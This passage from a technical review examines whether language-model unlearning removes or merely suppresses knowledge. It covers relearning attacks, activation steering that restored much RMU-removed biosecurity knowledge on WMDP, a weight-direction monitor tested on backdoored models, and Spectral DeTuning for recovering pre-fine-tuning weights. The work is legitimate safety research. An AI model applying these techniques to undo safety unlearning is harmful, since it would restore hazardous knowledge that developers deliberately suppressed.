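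They then paraphrased the forget-set questions before unlearning, so that suppressing one sentence pattern was no longer enough. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the paraphrases, retraining on similarly worded questions restored no names. The main experiments used rank-8 adapters, so a low-rank change could resist this particular test when the data was paraphrased. However, the models had also lost much of what they were supposed to keep. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones on the retain set was 0.41 with paraphrasing and 0.10 without it.

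Yoon and colleagues also found that retraining the fully fine-tuned models through an adapter recovered the names faster than retraining all the weights. They suggest this is because adapters confine the updates to a small set of low-rank parameters. But the adapter's learning rate was 50 times higher ($10^{-4}$ versus $2\times10^{-6}$), which could explain the difference by itself.

The gap nearly disappears in *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They retrained 14 versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, each unlearned with a different method, on 20 forget-set examples and measured how closely each model's answers to the other forget-set questions matched the originals. The overlap averaged 0.41 after retraining with a rank-8 adapter and 0.40 after retraining all the weights, and the adapter recovered slightly more in 12 of the 14 models. In the five models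 where they also tested a rank-32 adapter, it recovered a little less than the rank-8 one (0.41 compared with 0.44). A few directions are therefore enough to undo most unlearning, but this doesn't show how many directions the unlearning itself used.

Yin and colleagues argue that these models relearn easily because unlearning stops too early. They compare the probability of the correct token with that of the most likely alternative, at the point in the answer where the model is least certain. The correct token was typically about 55 times less likely than the alternative in a model trained without the forget set, but only 1.2 to 10 times less likely in the 14 unlearned models. Many forget losses stop lowering a token's probability once it is improbable, and the retain loss then keeps the model from changing further.

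Their remedy is a short extra round of training through a rank-32 adapter, with a forget loss that keeps pushing past that point. It lowered the average overlap after relearning from 0.41 to 0.18 with adapter retraining and from 0.40 to 0.13 with full retraining, but TOFU's model utility fell from 0.27 to 0.11. A low-rank change can therefore make relearning much harder, but it can also badly damage the rest of the model.

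Harder relearning doesn't mean that the knowledge is gone. On average, the extra training made the right token trillions of times less likely, relative to its competitor, than it was in the model that had never seen the forget set. Nothing would lead a model without the knowledge to single out the right answer in this way. Someone could exploit this by listing plausible answers and picking the one with an unusually low probability. The average score on a standard test for recognizing training text also fell from 0.85 to 0.17, where 0.5 means no signal, so reversing the test's results would again identify the forgotten text. By Deeb and Roger's definition, the knowledge was strongly suppressed rather than removed.

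*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* found the same pattern of activation changes and recovery with adapters of ranks 8 to 64 as with full fine-tuning, so the evidence from activations shows no weakness specific to adapters.

### Separating rank from size

No published experiment appears to compare adapters with full fine-tuning after matching them on forgetting, retained ability and the size of the weight change. Existing comparisons are uneven because trainers commonly use a learning rate for adapters that is at least ten times the rate for full fine-tuning. Yoon and colleagues, for example, unlearned at $10^{-4}$ with adapters and at $2\times10^{-6}$ or $5\times10^{-6}$ with full fine-tuning. When an adapter forgets more, or its forgetting better survives rounding of the weights, the cause could be its low rank, a larger weight change or both.

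A higher learning rate for the adapter doesn't guarantee a larger change to the weights. Each step in the thin matrix $B$ is multiplied by $A$, whose entries start small. With rank 16, a scale of $s = 1$ and starting entries of about 0.01 in $A$, the first Adam step at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ moves a typical weight by about $4\times10^{-6}$. In full fine-tuning, a step at $10^{-5}$ moves it by $10^{-5}$. The adapter's steps then get larger as both thin matrices grow, so its final change could be smaller or larger than that of full fine-tuning. Abitante and colleagues attribute their adapters' robustness to larger weight changes, but they don't report the size of the changes from adapters or full fine-tuning.

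A fair test would run unlearning with adapters and with full updates at several learning rates, saving many checkpoints. It would then pair adapter and full-update checkpoints that have equal forget-set accuracy, retain-set accuracy and Frobenius norm of $\Delta W$, retrain both models in each pair on the same subset of the forgotten facts, and test them on the rest. Retraining at several learning rates would keep one badly chosen rate from skewing the result. If the adapter models still recovered faster, the cap on rank would be the likely cause.

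Based on the toy memory, the tester could also vary the number of facts, using a rank-16 adapter to unlearn 10, 100 and then 1,000 unrelated facts. If the cap on rank forces adapters to block facts that full fine-tuning would delete, the adapter models should fall further behind the fully fine-tuned ones as the number of facts grows, and raising the rank should close the gap.

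## Whether the change can be identified and subtracted

Anyone who holds both the original and the unlearned weights can undo unlearning exactly, because $W_u - \Delta W = W_0$. This works at any rank, even if unlearning removed the knowledge completely, so it doesn't measure how deep the forgetting was. Two more informative questions are whether undoing only a few directions of the change restores the knowledge, and whether someone who has never had the original weights can work out what to subtract.

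### Spotting forgotten topics from a few directions

Zhong and Raghunathan used both sets of weights for three released models. In each layer, they computed $\Delta W$ for the two matrices that write the attention and feed-forward outputs into a token's activation vector. They kept the 20 strongest output directions of each $\Delta W$, or 40 per layer out of a possible 4,096.

They expected text on a forgotten topic to push activations unusually far along these directions. To find the usual range for each direction, they ran about 30,000 ordinary conversations, filtered to exclude the forgotten topic, through each model and recorded the highest and lowest cosine similarity between the direction and any token's activation. Their monitor flags an input if any token's similarity to a direction falls outside that direction's range.

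With $t$ directions and $n$ ordinary conversations, the chance of a false alarm is at most about $2t/n$, because the newest conversation has a $1/n$ chance of setting the record high for a given direction and a $1/n$ chance of setting the record low. For 1,000 directions and 30,000 conversations, this bound is about 7%. The measured rates were lower.

| Model | Flagged from the question | Flagged by the end of the answer | False alarms |
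|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter model | 86.0% | 91.0% | 1.8% |
| Zephyr with RMU | 34.2% | 36.2% | 0.7% |
| Circuit Breaker | 89.2% | 95.4% | 0.9% |

The low rate for Zephyr may come from how RMU works. If the released model follows the usual recipe, $\Delta W$ is zero outside three layers. In that case, at most 120 of the monitored directions are related to unlearning, and the rest are arbitrary.

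The directions can also reveal what a developer tried to remove. In a separate test, Zhong and Raghunathan left the forgotten topics in the conversations and collected those that produced the most extreme values for each direction. The words "Harry Potter" appeared in 1.8% of these conversations for the Harry Potter model and in at most 0.1% for five other models. The signal was weaker for Zephyr, the RMU model, where the word "virus" appeared in 0.6% of them, compared with 0.2% to 0.4% for the other models.

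A direction that responds to a forgotten topic doesn't necessarily cause the forgetting. To find out, one has to interfere with it.

### Removing the directions from the activations

Zhong and Raghunathan did this by steering, which means editing a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. When an input triggered one of the directions, they removed the activation's component along that direction from then until the end of the answer.

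Steering can remove a disturbance along a direction, but unlike subtracting part of $\Delta W$, it can't restore what the original model had there. Suppose an activation in the original model has a component of 3 along some direction, and unlearning adds 20. Subtracting the part of $\Delta W$ that added the 20 would return the component to 3, but steering sets it to 0.

For Zephyr with RMU, this restored much of the forgotten knowledge. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP questions and MMLU. The strict setting reacted to 0.94% of ordinary inputs, and the loose one to 8.54%.

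| Zephyr-7B | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.7% | 44.0% | 58.1% |
| After RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 57.1% |
| Steered, strict setting | 39.7% | 31.4% | 56.5% |
| Steered, loose setting | 56.2% | 34.3% | 57.0% |

The loose setting recovered 77% of the biosecurity accuracy and 39% of the cybersecurity accuracy that RMU had removed. The strict setting recovered only 26% and 20%, so the result depends heavily on how readily the steering intervenes.

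Although the directions come from a comparison with the original weights, a short list of directions to delete can hardly contain the answers to hundreds of biology questions. Most of the recovered knowledge must still have been in the unlearned weights, so RMU had suppressed it, as the blocking change did in the toy memory.

Steering was much less effective on the Harry Potter model. In the books, Aragog is a giant spider. When asked what kind of creature Aragog is, the unlearned model described a healing creature from a "Harry Huggins" story. After steering, its answer mentioned Harry Potter and described a giant spider, but attributed the books to R. L. Stine and placed the spider on a planet called Hexaria.

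Zhong and Raghunathan take this as a sign that RMU changes the model less deeply than the Harry Potter fine-tuning does. RMU leaves the computation that produces answers largely intact, so the model can answer again once the shift RMU adds to the activations is removed. The Harry Potter model was instead fine-tuned on altered facts, which trained it to give other answers, so removing a direction from it may not restore the right ones.

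The contrast has other possible explanations. The false answers may depend on more than 20 directions per matrix, or on matrices that the analysis left out. Steering may also have deleted something the model needed to answer correctly. The published evidence for this model is a sample answer with no accuracy score, so it doesn't establish that the true facts are gone from the weights. Deleting the strongest directions of $\Delta W$ from the weights themselves, as proposed earlier, would be a cleaner test.

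### A shift estimated from other facts

The steering directions for Zephyr came from the change that made it forget. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) asked whether a change that made a model forget something else would work equally well.

They translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, and taught its facts to Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B by full fine-tuning. They then trained the models, again updating every weight, to answer questions about two of the 200 authors with replies such as "I'm not sure". A separate language model scored whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, and human judges agreed with its scores in 89% of a sample. When Qwen learned and unlearned the facts in English, its score on the forgotten authors fell from 93 to about 3.

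To estimate the effect of unlearning in general, Xiang and colleagues took the model from before unlearning and made it forget a different set of authors. They averaged the resulting shift in activations at each layer. When they subtracted a multiple of this shift from the activations of the first unlearned model, Qwen regained more than half of its lost score in English, and Gemma regained about 90%. Random vectors of the same size had a much smaller effect.

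A shift estimated from English questions also brought back answers in the other languages, especially Chinese, and one estimated from Chinese questions worked about as well. The same pattern appeared whether the unlearning method was gradient ascent or NPO.

Their analysis splits the shift for each question $i$, at a given layer, into two parts:

$$h_{\text{after}}(i) - h_{\text{before}}(i) = g + \varepsilon_i .$$

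The vector $g$ is the same for every question, while $\varepsilon_i$ is specific to one question. In most languages, $g$ had about the same size at every layer, but $\varepsilon_i$ grew sharply in the last third of the network. The steering subtracts only an estimate of $g$, which is a single direction at each layer.

These models had no cap on the rank of their weight changes, yet one direction per layer accounted for a large part of the forgetting. Xiang and colleagues didn't measure $\Delta W$, so its rank in these models is unknown. But the result is what one would expect if a change with many directions acts mainly through a few. It also fits the idea of a shared inhibitor, because forgetting one set of authors produced nearly the same shift as forgetting another.

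Training a model to claim ignorance should favour such a shared shift, because the model learns to give the same kind of reply to every forgotten question. The results with gradient ascent and NPO, which don't teach a reply, suggest this isn't the whole explanation. The shifts may also have been more alike because the model had only two authors to forget, rather than a large and varied forget set.

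The recovery figures are upper limits because Xiang and colleagues chose the steering strength by its effect on the forgotten questions, to measure the worst case. They describe an attacker who can edit the unlearned model's activations and knows roughly what it has forgotten. But they also use the model from before unlearning to estimate $g$, and anyone who has that model can ask it the questions. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how unlearning works than about what an outsider could recover.

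### One unlearned model and no original

Sometimes an outsider has no access to the original weights. For example, a company might fine-tune a public model on its own documents, make it forget some of them, and release only the result. If the company used an adapter of rank $r$ for the forgetting and merged it, the released matrix is $W_u = W_0 + M$, where $W_0$ is the original matrix and $M$ has rank at most $r$.

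Knowing $r$ doesn't help to find $M$. For any matrix $N$ of rank at most $r$,

$$W_u = (W_u - N) + N,$$

so $W_u - N$ is a possible original and $N$ a possible change. A rank-16 matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 130,816 numbers that one can choose freely, and every choice fits the released weights perfectly.

(The two thin matrices are harder still to pin down. As *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) points out, $BA = (BM^{-1})(MA)$ for any invertible $r \times r$ matrix $M$, so even the exact product leaves $B$ and $A$ open. This doesn't matter for subtraction, which needs only the product.)

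An extra assumption about the original weights could narrow the choice. If trained weights have a typical spectrum, a change might stand out from it, as intruder dimensions do after some adapter training. Suppose the original is a square matrix of independent random numbers with $n$ rows and entries of typical size $s$. According to random-matrix theory, a rank-one change then produces a visible outlier in the spectrum only if its singular value exceeds $s\sqrt{n}$. For $n = 4096$ and $s = 0.02$, this limit is 1.28, so the rank-one change in the earlier bfloat16 example, with a singular value of 0.82, would not be visible. Real weights also have strong directions of their own that can far exceed this limit, so even a visible outlier might belong to the original.

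Zhong and Raghunathan tested whether the monitor could work without the original weights, though they used five backdoored models rather than unlearned ones. Each model had been trained to respond in a special way to a trigger phrase. They took the strongest directions of the fine-tuned weights instead of those of $\Delta W$, and checked whether the monitor still detected the phrase.

In two models, the monitor flagged every input that contained the trigger. In the other three, it flagged 45%, 43% and 7% of them by the end of the answer. It also flagged about 10% of ordinary conversations, so 7% is no better than chance. With the directions of $\Delta W$, the monitor had caught at least 99% of inputs with the trigger in all five models, with false alarms below 1%. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that structure left over from the random initial weights hides the change in some models.

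Subtraction would be harder than this kind of detection. A monitor needs only one direction that responds to the trigger, but restoring the weights requires every important direction of $M$, on both the input and output sides, at the right strength.

### Several versions of the same model

The ambiguity can disappear when a developer releases several versions of one model, each with its own merged adapter. Write the versions as $W_i = W_0 + M_i$. The unknown original cancels when one version is subtracted from another:

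$$W_1 - W_2 = M_1 - M_2 .$$

The difference has rank at most $2r$. For two rank-16 adapters, it confines both changes to 32 directions out of thousands.

Two versions still don't settle which part of the difference belongs to which change. Take two rank-one changes and look only at the two input and two output directions involved:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\2&1\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

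All four matrices on the right have rank one, so both splits are valid, but they lead to different originals. There are infinitely many other valid splits.

A third version normally removes the ambiguity. Let $U_i$ be the space of output directions of $M_i$. Assume that each $M_i$ has rank exactly $r$, that the three output spaces are independent, and that the three input spaces are also independent. Suppose that another matrix could also be the original, with changes $N_1$, $N_2$ and $N_3$ of rank at most $r$.

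Since $N_1 - N_2 = M_1 - M_2$ has rank $2r$, the output directions of $N_1$ and $N_2$ together must span exactly $U_1 + U_2$, so those of $N_1$ lie in $U_1 + U_2$. Comparing versions 1 and 3 shows that they also lie in $U_1 + U_3$. Because $U_1$, $U_2$ and $U_3$ are independent, these two sums share only $U_1$. So $N_1 - M_1$ has outputs only in $U_1$, and by the same reasoning $N_2 - M_2$ has outputs only in $U_2$. But both equal the difference between the true original and the supposed one. Since $U_1$ and $U_2$ are independent, this difference must be zero, so the supposed original is the true one.

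Block, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Learning Adaptable Foundation Models*, proved a similar theorem in order to train a shared base model that small adapters could easily fit to new tasks. In their linear model, each task's matrix is the shared one plus a symmetric change $UU^{\top}$ of rank $k$. With three or more tasks, only the true shared matrix fits all of them exactly. With two, there can be infinitely many exact solutions, but each differs from the true shared matrix by a matrix of rank at most $2k$.

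Surprisingly, three tasks are enough to make the solution unique whatever the rank, as long as the matrices are large compared with the total number of directions. In simulations by Block and colleagues, adding a third task improved the results, and adding more made little difference. They also constructed cases with three or more tasks in which a step-by-step search gets stuck at a wrong answer instead of reaching the unique solution, though this almost never happened with randomly chosen tasks.

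### Spectral DeTuning

The best-known attempt at such a recovery dates from 2024. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, introduced a method called Spectral DeTuning, which looks for one shared matrix $W$ and $n$ low-rank changes that together explain all the versions:

$$\min_{W,\,M_1,\dots,M_n}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert W_i - (W + M_i)\rVert_F^2 \quad\text{with}\quad \operatorname{rank}(M_i)\le r .$$

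Finding everything at once is hard, but each half of the problem has an exact solution when the other half is fixed. The method starts with the average of all the versions as its guess for $W$ and alternates between two steps:

1. With $W$ fixed, take the SVD of each $W_i - W$ and keep the top $r$ directions as the estimate of $M_i$.
2. With the $M_i$ fixed, set $W$ to the average of the matrices $W_i - M_i$.

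An idealized case shows why this converges. Suppose there are five mutually perpendicular changes of equal size, each with $r$ equal singular values. The first guess is $W_0 + 0.2\sum_j M_j$. Subtracting it from the first version leaves $0.8M_1$ minus a fifth of each other change, so the top $r$ directions are those of $M_1$. After the averaging step, the guess is $W_0 + 0.04\sum_j M_j$. The error shrinks by a factor of five in every round. With only two versions, the same subtraction leaves $0.5M_1 - 0.5M_2$. Both parts are equally large, so the method has no basis for keeping the directions of one over those of the other.

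Real changes have uneven singular values. With five versions, the strongest direction of $M_2$ outranks any direction of $M_1$ less than a quarter as strong in the first round. Horwitz and colleagues therefore begin with a single direction per version and add more as progress stalls. In tests on the image generator Stable Diffusion, this brought the mean squared error below $10^{-16}$ in over 95% of the layers, versus under 40% without the gradual start.

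The table shows the mean squared error per weight, averaged over layers on a logarithmic scale. Five versions were enough for the two image models, but the language model Mistral-7B needed more.

| Model | Versions | One version | Average of versions | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (ViT) | 5 | $10^{-4.6}$ | $10^{-5.2}$ | $10^{-15.9}$ |
| Stable Diffusion | 5 | $10^{-6.9}$ | $10^{-7.5}$ | $10^{-17.8}$ |
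| Mistral-7B, instruction training | 12 | $10^{-8.7}$ | $10^{-9.3}$ | $10^{-16.5}$ |
| Mistral-7B, preference training | 8 | $10^{-9.9}$ | $10^{-10.8}$ | $10^{-22.1}$ |

The recovered models also behaved almost exactly like the originals. The Stable Diffusion adapters came from a public website, so the method didn't depend on the experimenters making their own.

Higher ranks made recovery harder. In one of two comparisons on the image classifier, raising the adapter rank from 16 to 32 increased the error from $10^{-13.5}$ to $10^{-4.8}$, which is hardly a recovery. These matrices have 768 dimensions, enough room for several independent rank-32 changes, so the true original should still have been the only exact solution, but the search didn't find it.

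The adapter ranks don't have to be known in advance, because they can be calculated from the differences between versions. For example, if the differences between three versions, taken in pairs, have ranks 48, 24 and 40, and each of these is the sum of two adapter ranks, the adapters must have ranks 16, 32 and 8. Horwitz and colleagues tested a more general form of this calculation on hundreds of combinations and recovered every rank correctly.

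A full-rank difference indicates that a version came from another base model. But versions made by full fine-tuning also have full-rank differences, even when they share a base, so the method's central assumption doesn't hold for them. Horwitz and colleagues leave that case unsolved and think it is probably the hardest.

### Unlearned models as a special case

Horwitz and colleagues did not test any unlearned models, and no one appears to have published such a test since. The algebra gives some idea of when recovery could work.

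If several versions have each forgotten a different topic, nobody needs to recover the original, because each topic survives in the versions that were not meant to forget it. Recovery matters when every version has forgotten the same topic, but then the changes may share a part $S$, so that $M_i = S + E_i$. Each version is then $W_0$ plus the change $M_i$, but also $W_0 + S$ plus the smaller change $E_i$. A recovered "original" could therefore contain $S$, and with it a good part of the forgetting.

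The shared shift that Xiang and colleagues found makes such an overlap plausible, but adapters start from random input directions, which makes separately trained versions less alike. Recovery succeeded on the Mistral versions that Horwitz and colleagues used, even though each was trained on a random 80% of the same data. Training on the same data therefore doesn't by itself prevent recovery, but these versions were learning to follow instructions and preferences, and unlearning may produce more similar changes.

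Whether a change can be isolated also depends on how the developer releases updates. If each release continues from the last, the first is $W_0 + M_1$ and the second is $W_0 + M_1 + M_2$. Subtracting the first from the second isolates $M_2$, but removing $M_2$ from the second release only gives back the first, which is already public. $M_1$ is part of every release, so no comparison between them can separate it from $W_0$.

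Rounding would also make recovery less exact. For weights near 0.02, saving a merged model in bfloat16 adds a mean squared error of about $10^{-9}$, millions of times larger than the errors Spectral DeTuning achieved. For Mistral-7B, the whole change from fine-tuning was only about as large as this rounding error. Spectral DeTuning alone therefore wouldn't produce a near-perfect reconstruction from rounded versions, although an approximate one might restore some of the knowledge.
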